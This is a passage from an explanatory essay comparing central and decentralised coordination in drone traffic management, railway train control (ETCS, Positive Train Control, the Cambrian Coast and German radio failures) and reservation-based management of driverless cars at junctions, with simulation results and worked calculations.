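Whether drones could react to a conflict explains how the first two rows fit together. Under central planning there were few conflicts, but no drone could react to them, so every accurately predicted conflict became a breach. The decentralised drones had far more conflicts but resolved most of them. The hybrid had few conflicts, and its drones could react to them.

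Delay was spread most evenly across drones when there was no central planning. This is plausible because a planner that minimises the total flight time of all drones can delay a few of them for a long time if that saves the others more time in total. In dense traffic, the hybrid also delayed a minority of flights much longer than the rest.

Wind had little effect on the centralised concept at 1 and 3 knots but caused more intrusions at 5 knots, which is only a light breeze. Because the concept depended on drones keeping to their schedules, stronger wind might have made it perform worse than the decentralised one.

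### Why the central plan was no safer

CORDIS's *Metropolis 2*, the project's official summary, reports that joint planning of all flights was no safer than purely reactive avoidance, even without wind or rogue aircraft. This is surprising, since the planner had the details of every flight and nothing unexpected happened. The result stems from how the planner worked, which Bereziat, Cafieri and Vidosavljevic describe in a companion paper, *Metropolis II*.

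Suppose two drones will cross the same junction at the same altitude. If both leave on schedule, the first arrives at time *t*₁ and the second at *t*₂. The planner can delay their departures by *d*₁ and *d*₂. They stay far enough apart if

*t*₁ + *d*₁ + *s* ≤ *t*₂ + *d*₂

or if the corresponding condition holds with the second drone crossing first. Here *s* is the gap in time needed to keep 32 metres between them, about two seconds for drones flying at 15 metres per second.

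A scenario with 6,600 flights contains about 22 million pairs of flights. Most pairs never come near each other, but the remaining problem was still too large to solve exactly. Bereziat and colleagues therefore fixed the altitudes first and chose routes and departure times afterwards. They also allowed the planner to break the separation rule, adding a penalty to the total flight time for every second that two drones spent too close together. As a result, the plan itself included some intrusions. Others occurred because the simulated drones accelerated and turned more realistically than the planner assumed, and so reached junctions at slightly different times than planned.

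| Flights | Intrusions with no planning or avoidance | Intrusions with central planning | Reduction | Remaining intrusions per 100 flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 833 | 145 | 82% | 9 |
| 3,300 | 1,394 | 487 | 65% | 15 |
| 5,000 | 3,842 | 1,016 | 73% | 20 |
| 6,600 | 5,252 | 1,793 | 65% | 27 |

The plan removed most intrusions and made the rest shorter and less severe. It lengthened flights by about 10%, mainly through detours; less than 5% of the added time came from waiting on the ground. In the busiest of these scenarios there was still more than one intrusion for every four flights, and Bereziat and colleagues expected the drones to need some form of tactical avoidance as well. The two pure designs were similarly safe, but both were incomplete, so the result is weak evidence against central planning. It is still good evidence against relying on a plan without a backup.

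### What else differed

Each of the three teams also designed its own airspace outside the city centre. The centralised concept divided it into hexagonal cells and the decentralised one into irregular polygons, while the hybrid used a grid of rings and spokes. The hybrid's planner penalised routes through the centre, so much of its traffic went around the city, as on a ring road. Drones on such a route fly in nearly the same direction at nearly the same speed, so they seldom get in each other's way.

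The hybrid was safer partly because its peak traffic above the central streets was only about half as dense as in the other two concepts. When Veytia and colleagues compared intrusions there at equal densities, the hybrid was still safest, but by a smaller margin. The two pure designs were almost identical on this measure. The researchers suggest that drones confined to streets have so few possible manoeuvres that the street network affects safety more than the choice between planning and avoidance does.

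The ring road also explains much of the hybrid's delay, and keeping layers free for avoidance left its planner with only half the cruising space that the centralised planner had. NLR, which led the hybrid team, recommends the design for European cities and credits it with the highest safety and capacity. The published results support the safety claim but not the capacity claim, since Veytia and colleagues report that the hybrid achieved its safety partly by sacrificing capacity and efficiency.

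The decentralised concept still had a central monitor, so its performance is not an argument for doing without a centre altogether. *Very-low-level U-space Conflict Detection and Resolution*, by Badea, Morfin Veytia and colleagues, summarises a later experiment that shows more clearly how much such a monitor can contribute. A central service collected the locations of current conflicts and marked the areas where they clustered, and each drone decided for itself whether to fly around those areas. In heavy traffic this reduced intrusions by up to 30% compared with drones that always took the shortest route, and it lengthened the average journey by less than 6%. This monitor worked differently from the 2022 one, but the result suggests that central monitoring and advice can make traffic safer even when every drone controls its own flight.

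### The same streets for every design

Badea (2025), in *Conflict Detection and Resolution for Constrained Urban Airspace*, removed the difference in layout. In these simulations, all drones flew above the same one-way streets in central Vienna, each at one of ten fixed altitudes. Between 120 and 240 set off every minute. Badea compared four levels of central planning, each with and without local avoidance:

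- no planning, with altitudes assigned at random;
- a planned altitude for each drone;
- a planned altitude, route and departure time;
- all of these, plus a required arrival time at every waypoint, which the drone tried to meet by adjusting its speed.

In calm conditions, the fullest plan combined with local avoidance produced the fewest intrusions. Planning now did better than local avoidance alone, whereas the two had tied in 2022. Badea attributes this to an improved planner. The drones without a plan may also have been at a disadvantage compared with those in 2022, because they flew at random altitudes, could avoid each other only by slowing down or stopping, and received no advice about congestion.

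Most of the benefit came from the simplest kind of planning, choosing altitudes. Planning routes and departure times too added almost nothing unless the drones kept to a timetable along the way.

However, intrusions rose sharply at every level of planning when only 10% of flights left late, by an average of ten seconds. Because the gap at junctions is two seconds, a drone that is ten seconds late misses its slot by five times the gap. A drone that leaves on time but flies 1% slower than planned is about seven seconds late after a 700-second flight. Drones with a timetable could make up for light wind by adjusting their speed, but not safely for late departures. Local avoidance recovered part of the lost safety in all these cases.

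One remedy is to make the central plan less exact. *Resilient conflict detection and resolution for high-uncertainty constrained urban airspace operations* (Badea, Ellerbroek and colleagues, 2025) replaced the timetable with a limit on how many drones could pass each junction. In the strictest version, the planner allowed one drone per altitude in any 20-second window. Because the windows overlapped, this put planned crossings at least ten seconds apart. The aim was to spread the traffic out so that drones would face simpler conflicts, usually with one other drone at a time, rather than to prevent each conflict.

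The researchers combined this with a cautious local rule. A drone considers every street that a nearby drone could take, and if the other drone is closer to a junction where they might meet, it stops short of that junction. It brakes at the last moment, so it avoids slowing down for conflicts that disappear when the other drone turns off. The rule does not require drones to reveal their routes. Badea and colleagues report that, in the group's earlier tests, it performed as well as methods in which drones broadcast their intentions.

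Across 660 scenarios with more than 7 million flights, the strictest flow limit and the cautious rule together gave the fewest intrusions in calm conditions. Late departures hardly affected their safety but made the timetable less safe. The timetable still performed well in wind because drones could adjust their speed. The extra robustness added about 20 seconds, or 5%, per flight.

The looser plan still took a lot of computation. Under the strictest limit, a 16-core processor needed between 6 and 26 minutes to find a plan that kept each batch of flights within every limit, and in one case it had not found one after half an hour. Those times are acceptable for parcels but slow for hot food. Badea and colleagues ran every scenario with both a planner and local avoidance, so their results show how to divide the work between the centre and the drones, but not what would happen without a central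 planner.

All these figures come from simulations with simplified wind. The simulations did not test sensor errors or slow communications, and the two 2025 studies also left out take-off and landing, where drones compete for the same landing pads. The Metropolis project flew real drones in six demonstration scenarios, two of which included communication with a drone traffic service. Such demonstrations can show that the equipment works together, but not what happens when thousands of drones fly over the same city.

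### Several providers and no single controller

The United States and the European Union both rely on several companies to provide traffic services, rather than building a single planner like Vienna's. These companies exchange their customers' flight plans, which allows strategic separation among peers, an arrangement that none of the three Vienna concepts included. Some proposals for registers of AI agents have a similar federated structure.

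A 2021 standard from ASTM International sets out how the exchange can work. A provider describes a planned flight as a series of blocks of airspace, each with a start and an end time. It then checks a shared directory to see which other providers have flights in the area. The directory doesn't give the full details of those flights, so the provider requests them directly from the others and checks for overlaps. If it finds none, it registers the new flight. The directory accepts the entry only if the provider holds the latest version of every neighbouring plan, so two providers cannot unknowingly book the same block at the same moment. Cursor's coding agents used the same method for their shared task file.

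The directory is central, but it does not choose routes or decide who flies. Several organisations can run synchronised copies of it, so the system can keep running if one machine is lost. Copies that run identical software could still fail together, as the two British flight-planning systems did in 2023.

The Vienna results only partly apply to this design. A late drone can miss its booked block just as it can miss its slot at a junction. Providers can make the blocks larger to allow for wind and delay, but then fewer flights fit into the same airspace.

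In the European Union, the rules for these services, known as U-space, have applied since January 2023. Member states decide where to establish U-space airspace. Inside it, every drone flight needs an authorisation from a certified provider, which checks the plan against flights already authorised. Emergency services and other special operations have priority, and otherwise priority goes to whoever applies first. This is simpler than joint planning and needs no central authority to weigh one company's flights against another's. But Bereziat and colleagues point out that planning flights in order of application is unlikely to minimise total flight time. It also favours operators who can book early. A parcel company may know its deliveries the night before, while a restaurant learns of an order minutes before the drone must leave. CORDIS also warns that strict planning in advance may reduce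 both access to the airspace and its capacity.

In the United States, the FAA allowed the delivery companies Wing and Zipline to share airspace near Dallas in 2024 by exchanging flight plans. General rules for flights beyond the operator's line of sight have taken longer. AUVSI's *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, an analysis by the drone industry's trade association, describes a patchwork of waivers and exemptions that has made such flights hard to expand. In August 2025, the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* proposed rules to replace it. Part 108 would govern the flights, and Part 146 would certify the companies that provide the traffic services supporting them.

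Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the FAA had not issued the final rule by 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline. The White House office that examines new regulations had been reviewing it since 10 July. Meanwhile, the FAA is continuing its trials with a second phase of its BEYOND programme, which will examine drone flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders (Daleo, 2026, *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*).

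Exchanging plans keeps drones apart only if everyone in the airspace takes part, and light crewed aircraft often do not. The European rules require crewed aircraft in U-space airspace to broadcast their position unless air traffic control is handling them. The American proposal would let many of them fly without broadcasting but would require them to give way to drones in some circumstances, with exceptions near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. This would put a heavy burden on pilots, who would have to spot a small drone in time to avoid it. A drone would need its own sensors to detect an aircraft that transmits nothing, because collision-avoidance systems such as TCAS rely on radio replies. The FAA reopened public comments on these provisions in January 2026. According to Ryan, the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US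 Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

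## Train control: central permission to move

A train can go only where the rails lead, and only after the owner of the track has admitted it. Railways therefore have no equivalent of the light aircraft that shares airspace with drones and broadcasts nothing. Central control is easier on railways than in the air, and also more necessary because of the physics of trains.

A train cannot swerve, and if two trains meet head-on on a single track, one has to reverse. Steel wheels grip steel rails weakly, so trains brake gently. At a deceleration of 0.8 metres per second squared, a train needs about 1.2 kilometres to stop from 160 km/h and 4.3 kilometres from 300 km/h. No driver can rely on seeing a stationary train that far ahead. Local autonomy works on rails only where trains are slow enough to stop within the distance the driver can see. Trams have long run this way, and according to the National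 Academies Press' *Transit Capacity and Quality of Service Manual* (2013), driving by sight allows relatively high throughput but only a low top speed.

The rails also simplify the coordinator's task, because a train can conflict only with the trains directly ahead and behind and with those that share its junctions or single-track sections. The planner for Vienna's drones had far more possible conflicts to check.

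### How permission reaches the train

In the European Train Control System (ETCS), a train may move only within a movement authority, which is permission to run to a given point on the line. Level 2 of the system sends this permission by radio, so the line needs no signals beside the track. Britain first installed it on the Cambrian lines in Wales, in 2011. RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by the British rail accident investigators, describes the equipment there. In outline, Level 2 works as follows:

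1. The train measures how far it has travelled since it last passed a beacon on the track, and reports its position by radio.
2. A signaller requests a route for the train. A computer called the interlocking checks the request against the state of the track and against other trains' routes.
3. The radio block centre, a computer at the control centre, combines the route with the gradients and speed limits along it and sends the train a movement authority.
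4. The onboard computer calculates how fast the train may go at each point if it is to stop in time, and shows the driver the current limit.
5. If the driver exceeds the limit, the onboard computer applies the brakes.

As the train advances, it releases the track behind it, and the radio block centre can assign that track to another train. Each centre covers only part of a network. DB InfraGO, which runs most of Germany's tracks, installed three for about 100 kilometres of the Rhine Valley line.

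The coordinator decides how far a train may go, but the train calculates its own braking and enforces the limit. If the radio fails, the train keeps its last movement authority and must stop by the end of it. Depending on the railway's settings, the onboard computer may also brake earlier if no message arrives for a certain time.

Railways applied this principle long before they had computers. In a traditional system, a weak electric current runs through the rails of each section of track. A train's wheels and axles short-circuit the current, and the signal behind the train turns red. A broken wire also cuts off the current and turns the signal red.

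Under the ETCS safety target, system faults may cause a train to exceed its safe speed or distance at most twice in a billion hours of running. For 1,000 trains running day and night, that is about once every 57 years.

### The American overlay

The United States chose a system that keeps the old form of permission. In 2008, after a collision between a commuter train and a freight train killed 25 people in Chatsworth, California, Congress required Positive Train Control on main lines that carry passengers or certain hazardous materials. By the end of 2020, railways had it working on all of the roughly 58,000 route miles the law covered.

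In the version most freight railways use, an onboard computer locates the train on a stored map of the track using satellite positioning. It receives the state of the signals and the dispatcher's instructions by radio. If the train is about to pass a stop signal or is going too fast, the computer warns the driver, then applies the brakes if the driver does not slow down. Signals and dispatchers still give permission to move, and the computer intervenes only when the driver makes a mistake.

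Like Positive Train Control, ETCS corrects drivers' mistakes, so the two systems differ most when they fail. If Positive Train Control fails, the train loses a safety check, but the signals still work and federal rules let it continue under restrictions. Under ETCS, a train that loses contact with its radio block centre can't receive further permission to move.

An overlay cannot bring trains closer together than the underlying signals allow, and it may push them further apart. The effect on capacity was still unclear in 2013, when the National Academies manual appeared. According to the manual, lines with only a few types of train would probably lose little capacity, but lines that mix freight and passenger traffic might lose some, because the computer has to allow for the worst braking that could reasonably occur.

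### The gain from knowing exactly where a train is

A fixed-block system divides the line into sections, and the coordinator detects only which sections are occupied. It cannot distinguish a train that has just entered a section from one that has almost left it. In a moving-block system, each train frequently reports its exact position, and the coordinator protects only the track the train occupies, plus a margin.

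Suppose trains 150 metres long follow one another at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and brake at 0.8 m/s². The braking distance is

*v*² / 2*b* = 20² / (2 × 0.8) = 250 metres.

With a safety margin of 50 metres, the front of a train must be at least 250 + 150 + 50 = 450 metres behind the front of the train ahead. At 20 metres per second, a train covers that distance in 22.5 seconds. With fixed blocks of 400 metres, the following train must be able to stop before the start of the block that the train ahead occupies, even if the rear of the train ahead has nearly left it. This can add as much as 400 metres, so the required distance is up to 850 metres, or 42.5 seconds.

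On a line without stations, moving blocks would therefore allow 89% more trains. But most busy lines have stations, and while a train stands at a platform, the next one has to wait behind it. The last two rows of the table add a 45-second stop and a 20-second reserve for small delays, the manual's usual assumptions. For simplicity, they leave out the time trains lose slowing down and speeding up.

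| | Moving blocks | Fixed blocks of 400 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the fronts of two trains | 450 m | 850 m |
| Interval without stops | 22.5 s | 42.5 s |
| Trains per hour without stops | 160 | 85 |
| Interval with stops | 87.5 s | 107.5 s |
| Trains per hour with stops | 41 | 33 |

Moving blocks still save 20 seconds per train, but the gain in capacity falls from 89% to 23%. The manual's more detailed calculation gives a minimum interval of 97 seconds between trains with moving blocks, or 37 trains an hour. It puts the limit for conventional signals at about 30, so the gain is again a little under a quarter.

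London Underground introduced moving blocks on the Jubilee line in 2011. The peak timetable had 24 trains an hour before the change and 30 within a few years, a 25% increase. Moving blocks account for only part of the increase, because the same project introduced automatic driving, which the manual estimates adds 2% to 4% by itself.

Irregular stops can reduce a line's capacity by as much as moving blocks increase it. The US Transportation Research Board (TRB) timed stops at Queens Plaza station in New York over one morning peak hour. The average was 42.7 seconds and the longest was 125. The signals there required another 55 seconds between trains. If every stop had been average, the line could have carried nearly 37 trains an hour. To allow for the variation, TRB uses a stop of 75 seconds in its formula, which reduces the result to between 27 and 28.

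Moscow's metro runs 40 trains an hour with conventional signals by limiting stops to 25 seconds and keeping strictly to the timetable. A clock in each station shows how many seconds have passed since the last train left. By comparison, the manual calculates 37 trains an hour for moving blocks with longer stops. A coordinator with more exact information is useful on a busy metro, but punctual trains and quick boarding can achieve as much.

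### Wrong data on the Cambrian line

In October 2017, seven temporary speed restrictions applied on the Cambrian Coast line, all on the approaches to level crossings where people could not see a train at full speed early enough to cross safely. No trackside signs marked them. Signallers at the control centre in Machynlleth entered the restrictions at a terminal, and a server passed them to the radio block centre, which included them in the movement authorities.

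Just after 23:00 on 19 October, the equipment on one train requested a stretch of track that it had already released and that now belonged to another train. The radio block centre restarted itself, which was the intended safe response to such a conflict. Such restarts happened 10 to 12 times a year. Permanent speed limits were stored in memory that survived a restart, but the server had to resend temporary ones.

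This time the server sent nothing, because one thread of its software, a part of the program with its own task, had failed, probably because of a corrupted database. The same thread also processed the data that came back from the radio block centre for the signallers' screen, so the screen kept showing the restrictions from before the restart, with green flags marking them as in force. The signallers' procedure was to compare the screen with a printed list, and the two matched. Trains began to move again at about 23:19.

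The next morning, three trains ran over the line and none of their drivers reported a problem. At about 10:02, a fourth passed through a 30 km/h restriction near Barmouth at about 80 km/h. At that speed, a person who saw the train from a given distance would have had three eighths of the intended time to get across. No accident resulted. The driver reported that the cab display was wrong, and a technician discovered that no train was receiving the temporary restrictions. Drivers also get a weekly notice of restrictions, so they could notice the fault without relying on the server.

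Several restarts did not help, and at 11:51 the technician called the supplier, Ansaldo STS. Signallers and drivers had meanwhile switched to spoken and written instructions. Staff eventually deleted the server's stored data, re-entered the restrictions and sent a test train along the line at reduced speed. Normal service resumed at 15:50. Nobody saved the server's logs before the system overwrote them, so RAIB could not establish for certain why the thread had failed.

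The designers knew that the server was less dependable than the radio block centre. European standards grade such equipment from 1 to 4, with 4 the safest, and the radio block centre was built to level 4 and the server to level 2. The signallers' check was meant to compensate for the server's lower level, but such a check adds safety only if the signallers' information comes by a separate route from the trains'. In this system, one software thread supplied the information to both the trains and the signallers' screen. Engineers in France had written the specification without stating that the routes must be separate, and the software team in Spain was probably unaware of the need.

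Engineers on a French high-speed line with the same type of server removed the weakness by accident. To spare maintenance staff in another building from confirming the restrictions after every restart, they moved the restrictions into memory that survived a restart. Ansaldo could have done the same in Wales but thought it unnecessary because the signallers were checking the screen. The independent safety assessor for the Cambrian project had accepted a review of the French system done before the French engineers made this change.

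RAIB made five recommendations, most about how the industry should assess safety-critical software and learn from its failures. Work on them took years, and the rail regulator's letter *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2024) listed two of them as closed more than four years after RAIB's report.

### Silent radio in Germany

Most German main lines still have signals beside the track. Drivers and control centres talk over a digital railway radio called GSM-R, the same technology that carries ETCS messages. If the radio fails, drivers can still see the signals, but nobody can radio them a warning in an emergency.

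On 8 October 2022, the train radio failed across northern Germany at about 6:30 in the morning, and trains had to stop. *Angriff auf die Kommunikationskabel der Deutschen Bahn in NRW* (2022), a report by North Rhine-Westphalia's interior ministry, attributes the failure to unknown people who deliberately cut two fibre-optic cables some 400 kilometres apart, one in Berlin and one near Herne. Trains began to run again from about 9:30, but the backlog took until the following night to clear.

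The two cables were supposed to back each other up, according to the encyclopedia article *October 2022 German railway attack*. The distance between them protected the radio against a digger or a local fire, but not against people who damaged both. Their motive remains disputed. A 2023 German press report attributed the damage to greed rather than sabotage, while a government answer published by the Bundestag, the federal parliament, lists the case among attacks on the railway.

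A larger failure followed late in the evening of 23 June 2026, without any attack. Every train in Germany stopped for about two hours, as ABC News reported in *German railway says outage that halted all trains was caused by scheduled work* (2026). The network has about 33,400 kilometres of line and carries an average of 50,000 trains a day.

Baden-Württemberg's transport ministry explained the cause in reply to questions from Nüssle (2026), in *Bundesweite Einstellung des Schienenverkehrs durch eine GSM-R-Störung*. During planned maintenance, technicians replaced a network switch, a device that distributes data. A software error followed but produced no fault message. The backup system was fully working, but it was set to start only when a fault message arrived. Staff had to rule out a cyberattack before they switched to the backup by hand, after about 90 minutes.

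Railway rules require an orderly halt when all communications fail, with passenger trains held at suitable platforms. The ministry knows of no effect on safety. In the south-west of the country, the failure delayed 476 passenger trains by an average of 29 minutes and 137 freight trains by an average of 100 minutes. Some regional railways in Baden-Württemberg had their own radio systems, and trains largely kept running on the lines those systems covered.

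VDE, the German association of electrical engineers, considers GSM-R vulnerable because it is a centralised, hierarchical network. It argues that faults in public mobile networks almost always stay local. The experience of the regional railways supports this view, since separate radio systems limited how far the failure spread. Centralisation explains why the stoppage was nationwide, but not why it lasted so long, which was because the backup depended on a message that never arrived.

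For the same reason, more backups would not have been enough. The ministry wants railways to keep the public mobile network as a backup for the radio. Deutsche Bahn, the state-owned railway company, already had such a backup behind its second system, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Ausfall des Funksystems* (2026). Neither the second system nor the mobile backup started automatically. The company has since paused replacement of the component until the manufacturer corrects the fault. It now allows maintenance of the radio system only between midnight and 4 a.m., and only on the twin system not in use.

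### Silent and wrong centres

A train needs only a clock to detect that messages from the centre have stopped arriving. If none arrives within a set time, the onboard computer can brake, and the train stands still until somebody restores contact. The stop is disruptive, but everybody notices the problem at once.

A centre that sends wrong data is harder to detect than one that stops sending, because its messages still arrive on time and in the correct format. The onboard computers in Wales enforced the speed limits they had received and could not detect that seven were missing. The error lasted almost 11 hours, from the evening restart until a driver reported it. It delayed nobody in that time, but it endangered people at level crossings. The German failure of 2026 caused no known danger, although it delayed hundreds of trains in the south-west alone.

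Designers can therefore make a centre safer by having it stop sending output whenever its data may be wrong, as the British flight-planning system did in 2023, though this causes more frequent stoppages. The Cambrian radio block centre did this when it restarted in response to a conflict between two trains. But the restart erased the speed restrictions, and trains began to move again before anyone had reliably checked that the restrictions had been restored. Designers need to set the conditions for resuming as carefully as the conditions for stopping.

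Each component in the centre can send a regular signal that it is working, and the backup can start when the signal stops. This might have shortened the German outage, provided that the signal depended on the part that failed. Regular signals are not enough to catch wrong data, since a component can keep sending them while its data are wrong. The data must also be compared with information from a separate source. RAIB concluded that either separate data routes or monitoring of the failed thread would have prevented the loss of the speed restrictions.

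How safe it is to lose radio contact also depends on where trains stop. In Germany, staff could hold passenger trains at platforms. On a line that relies entirely on movement authorities sent by radio, a train might stop in a tunnel or on a bridge because its authority ended there. A coordinator can reduce this risk by granting authorities that end at stations or other suitable places, but longer authorities reserve more track and so reduce throughput.

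### Trains that reserve their own track

Moving-block systems already divide the computing between the trains and a control centre. Train-centred control also lets the trains set their own movement authorities. A central office still gives each train its timetable and route. The onboard computer works out which stretches of track the train needs, then contacts the train ahead, which reports where its rear is and releases track as it leaves. At junctions, a small trackside controller moves the points and lets only one train reserve them at a time, as a driverless car might reserve a slot at a crossing.

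The direct gain in throughput is small. If trains save half a second by messaging each other instead of going through a centre, the interval in the earlier example falls from 22.5 to 22 seconds. With station stops it falls from 87.5 to 87 seconds, a drop of less than 1%. Savings on trackside equipment are a stronger argument for communication between trains.

Trains could follow even more closely if they also exchanged their speeds and braking. The example allows 250 metres for braking in case the train ahead stops dead, but that train would normally need about 250 metres to brake too. If the second train could rely on that and needed two seconds to react, it could follow at 240 metres instead of 450. Engineers call this virtual coupling. It becomes dangerous when the first train derails or hits something, because that train then stops in a much shorter distance than it would by braking.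 Much of the gain would also be lost at stations, as it is with moving blocks.

With train-centred control, no single radio block centre can stop every train on a line, but one software fault still can if all the trains run the same software. A train that stops communicating keeps its reservations, so the trains behind it cannot proceed normally until someone locates it. On a single-track line, two trains travelling in opposite directions can also block each other if each has reserved the stretch the other needs next. To prevent this, either each train must reserve the whole way to the next passing place before it sets off, or a central planner must decide which goes first.

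The Chinese city of Qingdao opened its metro line 6 in April 2024 with a system in which trains communicate directly with each other and calculate their own movement authorities. This is good evidence that the method can work in daily service. We can't tell much from it about whether the method works better than a control centre, because the line was new and had no earlier service to compare it with.

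Converting an existing line is harder, because the old trains and equipment have to keep working during the change. Lille, in France, ordered a train-centred system for its first metro line in 2012, and the project ran years behind schedule. Both cities also had the advantage of working on metro lines, which have one operator and similar trains that stay coupled. Main lines carry many companies' freight trains, and a wagon that breaks loose from one sends no message to the train behind.

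## Driverless cars at a junction: with and without a manager

A car can stop far sooner than a train. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, it stops in about 23 metres, well within the range of its sensors. So a driverless car can approach a junction without anyone's permission and still halt at the line if the way is not clear. Engineers can therefore choose between a central manager and an agreement among the cars. Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, worked on both designs in the 2000s and tested them in simulation.

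### Reserving a crossing

Dresner and Stone first described the managed junction in 2004 and set out the full system in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (2008). Each junction has its own manager, a computer that exchanges radio messages with approaching cars. A car sends a request that gives its expected arrival time and speed, the way it will turn, its size, and how hard it can accelerate and brake. The manager divides the junction into a grid of tiles and simulates the car's path across them in small time steps. If another car has already reserved one of those tiles for the same time, the manager rejects the request. Otherwise it reserves the tiles and sends a confirmation, which also sets the car's exit lane and its acceleration inside the junction. No car may enter without a confirmation. The first car to request the tiles gets them, a rule called "first come,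 first served".

Suppose a junction has one lane in each direction and is divided into a grid of four tiles. Cars drive on the right and spend one second on each tile. Car A is heading south, car B east and car C north.

| Request | Tiles the car needs | Manager's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Car A | North-west in second 10, south-west in second 11 | Confirmed |
| Car B | South-west in second 11, south-east in second 12 | Rejected, because A holds the south-west tile in second 11 |
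| Car C | South-east in second 10, north-east in second 11 | Confirmed |
| Car B, arriving one second later | South-west in second 12, south-east in second 13 | Confirmed |

Car B loses one second, whereas at a traffic light it might have waited through a whole red phase. Car C asked later than B but crosses first, because no other car holds a tile it needs. If the manager had treated the whole junction as one tile, A and C could not have crossed at the same time either, even though their paths never meet.

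Finer grids generally let more cars cross at once, but the computing work grows with the square of the number of tiles along each side. With two lanes in each direction, however, a three-by-three grid caused more delay than a two-by-two grid, because cars travelling in opposite directions had to compete for the middle row.

The simulations exposed other problems with the simple rule. Cars never arrive exactly on time, so the manager keeps each tile free for a moment before and after a crossing. Queues also lasted too long because cars further back expected to speed up soon and reserved tiles that the car at the front needed. The manager does not receive the cars' positions, but it can estimate a car's distance by multiplying its arrival speed by the time until it arrives. After rejecting a car, it rejects any car that seems to be further back in the same lane until the one in front has a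 slot. A rejected car must also wait up to half a second before asking again, which guards against the kind of flood that agents caused in Anthropic's job-queue test.

### What the manager leaves to the cars

Dresner and Stone decided against having the manager drive the cars itself because a fully central system would be more vulnerable to the failure of a single part, would need massive computing power, and would control cars in situations they can handle alone. They also wanted messages to be few and short, partly to respect each car's privacy.

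The central manager controls only the crossing. The car steers, follows the road, keeps its distance and decides when to send a request. If one manager breaks down, only its junction closes. The cars receive no information about each other or about the manager's rule for granting slots, so a city could change that rule without changing the cars. For example, the manager could imitate a traffic light by granting only slots that fall within a green phase.

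Lost messages can waste time but cannot cause a collision. A car treats a slot as its own only after it receives a confirmation, while the manager treats the slot as taken once it sends one. If the confirmation is lost, the reserved tiles stay empty and the car sends another request. If the manager stops sending messages, cars wait at the line, much as a train under ETCS stops at the end of its movement authority.

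### Delay compared with traffic lights

Delay here means the extra travel time that a junction causes. An early simulation by Dresner and Stone used a junction with one lane in each direction, a speed limit of 25 metres per second and no turning traffic. When one car arrived per second across all directions, traffic lights with periods of 10, 30 and 50 seconds all had more traffic than they could handle. With a four-tile manager, the average delay was less than a tenth of a second.

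The full version had three lanes in each direction, turning cars, and a grid of 24 by 24 tiles. With up to about 2.5 cars per second, the average delay was at most about 0.35 seconds. When the manager imitated a stop sign, the delay was about three seconds even in light traffic.

The traffic lights in these tests ran on fixed cycles, which are easier to outperform than lights that respond to queues. The results also depend on having almost no human drivers. To accommodate human drivers, the manager can run ordinary lights and let driverless cars cross on red wherever the tiles are free. This reduced average delay only moderately when half the drivers were human, or even a tenth. When fewer than a tenth were human, the manager could give a green light to one lane at a time, leaving most of the junction free for reservations. Average delay then fell sharply, but in light traffic the human drivers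 waited longer than they would have at an ordinary light.

### When one car stops

Much of the gain in throughput comes from planning for cars on crossing paths to pass each other by small margins. A car's own sensors register such a pass as an imminent collision, so the cars have to ignore the other vehicles they detect inside the junction and follow the manager's plan.

Dresner and Stone (2008), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles*, examined what happens when the plan fails. In each simulation, they made one car stop dead at a random place in a busy junction. Any car that touched a crashed car also crashed and stayed where it was. They then counted crashed cars for a minute. The table gives the average number of crashed cars, including the first, from their longer paper.

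| Response to the first crash | Three lanes per direction | Six lanes per direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 90.9 |
| Manager grants no more slots | 2.63 | 3.23 |
| It also sends a warning, which 60% of cars receive | 1.89 | 2.69 |
| It also sends a warning, which all cars receive | 1.36 | 1.77 |

With six lanes and no response, the rate of collisions did not fall until more than 70 cars had crashed. Refusing new slots was enough to prevent most of these collisions, because cars without a slot stop at the line even if they never receive a warning. When every car received the warning, more than 60% of incidents involved only the car that the researchers had stopped.

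The warning gives the cars back some of their autonomy. Cars that can still stop outside the junction do so, even if they hold a slot. Those inside start using their sensors again and brake only if they detect an imminent collision. The researchers first considered making every car brake at once, but this would have stranded cars that could have driven clear of the junction.

These results depend on the manager detecting the crash. The main experiments assumed that it did so immediately, for example through a signal from an airbag sensor. In further tests, each second of delay did about as much harm as failing to warn a fifth of the cars. A warning delayed by five seconds was almost useless.

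Dresner and Stone argue that such a junction could still be safer than today's. Suppose every accident today involves only one car, and the new system has 70% fewer accidents with 3.23 cars in each. The number of crashed cars would then be 0.3 × 3.23 = 0.97 times today's. They consider a much larger reduction realistic, because a US government report attributed over 95% of accidents to driver error. Their argument depends on software adding few errors of its own.

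The experiments also tested failures in the cars but not in the manager. A manager with wrong data, like the server on the Cambrian line, could confirm two conflicting slots. Since the cars ignore each other inside the junction, they would have no independent way to catch the mistake.

### Capacity at equal safety

If planned near misses account for much of the gain, a fair comparison has to apply the same safety rules to reservations and traffic lights. *Revisiting Street Intersections Using Slot-Based Systems* (Tachet, Santi and colleagues, 2016) does this with queueing theory for two single-lane roads that cross. A car may enter a short gap after another from the same road, but must leave a longer gap, equal to its stopping distance, after one from the crossing road. The difference is about 1.47 seconds.

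These gaps make the order of the cars important. Suppose the short gap is 1 second and the long one 2.47 seconds. If equal traffic arrives at random on both roads and the manager serves whoever comes first, half the cars follow one from the other road. The average gap is then (1 + 2.47) / 2 = 1.735 seconds, which allows about 2,075 cars an hour. If the manager instead lets groups of *k* cars from each road cross together, only one car in *k* needs the long gap, and the average is

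1 + 1.47 / *k* seconds.

Groups of ten raise the capacity to about 3,140 cars an hour. The limit is 3,600, the capacity of a single road with no junction.

Tachet and colleagues found the same pattern in their full analysis. As the permitted group size grew, capacity rose to twice that of a fixed-cycle traffic light. Letting cars through first come, first served gave barely more capacity than the light, but it greatly reduced delay because a light loses five to eight seconds at each phase change.

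| Cars arriving per second | Average delay at a fixed-cycle light | First come, first served | Grouped slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.5 s | 1.1 s | 1.0 s |
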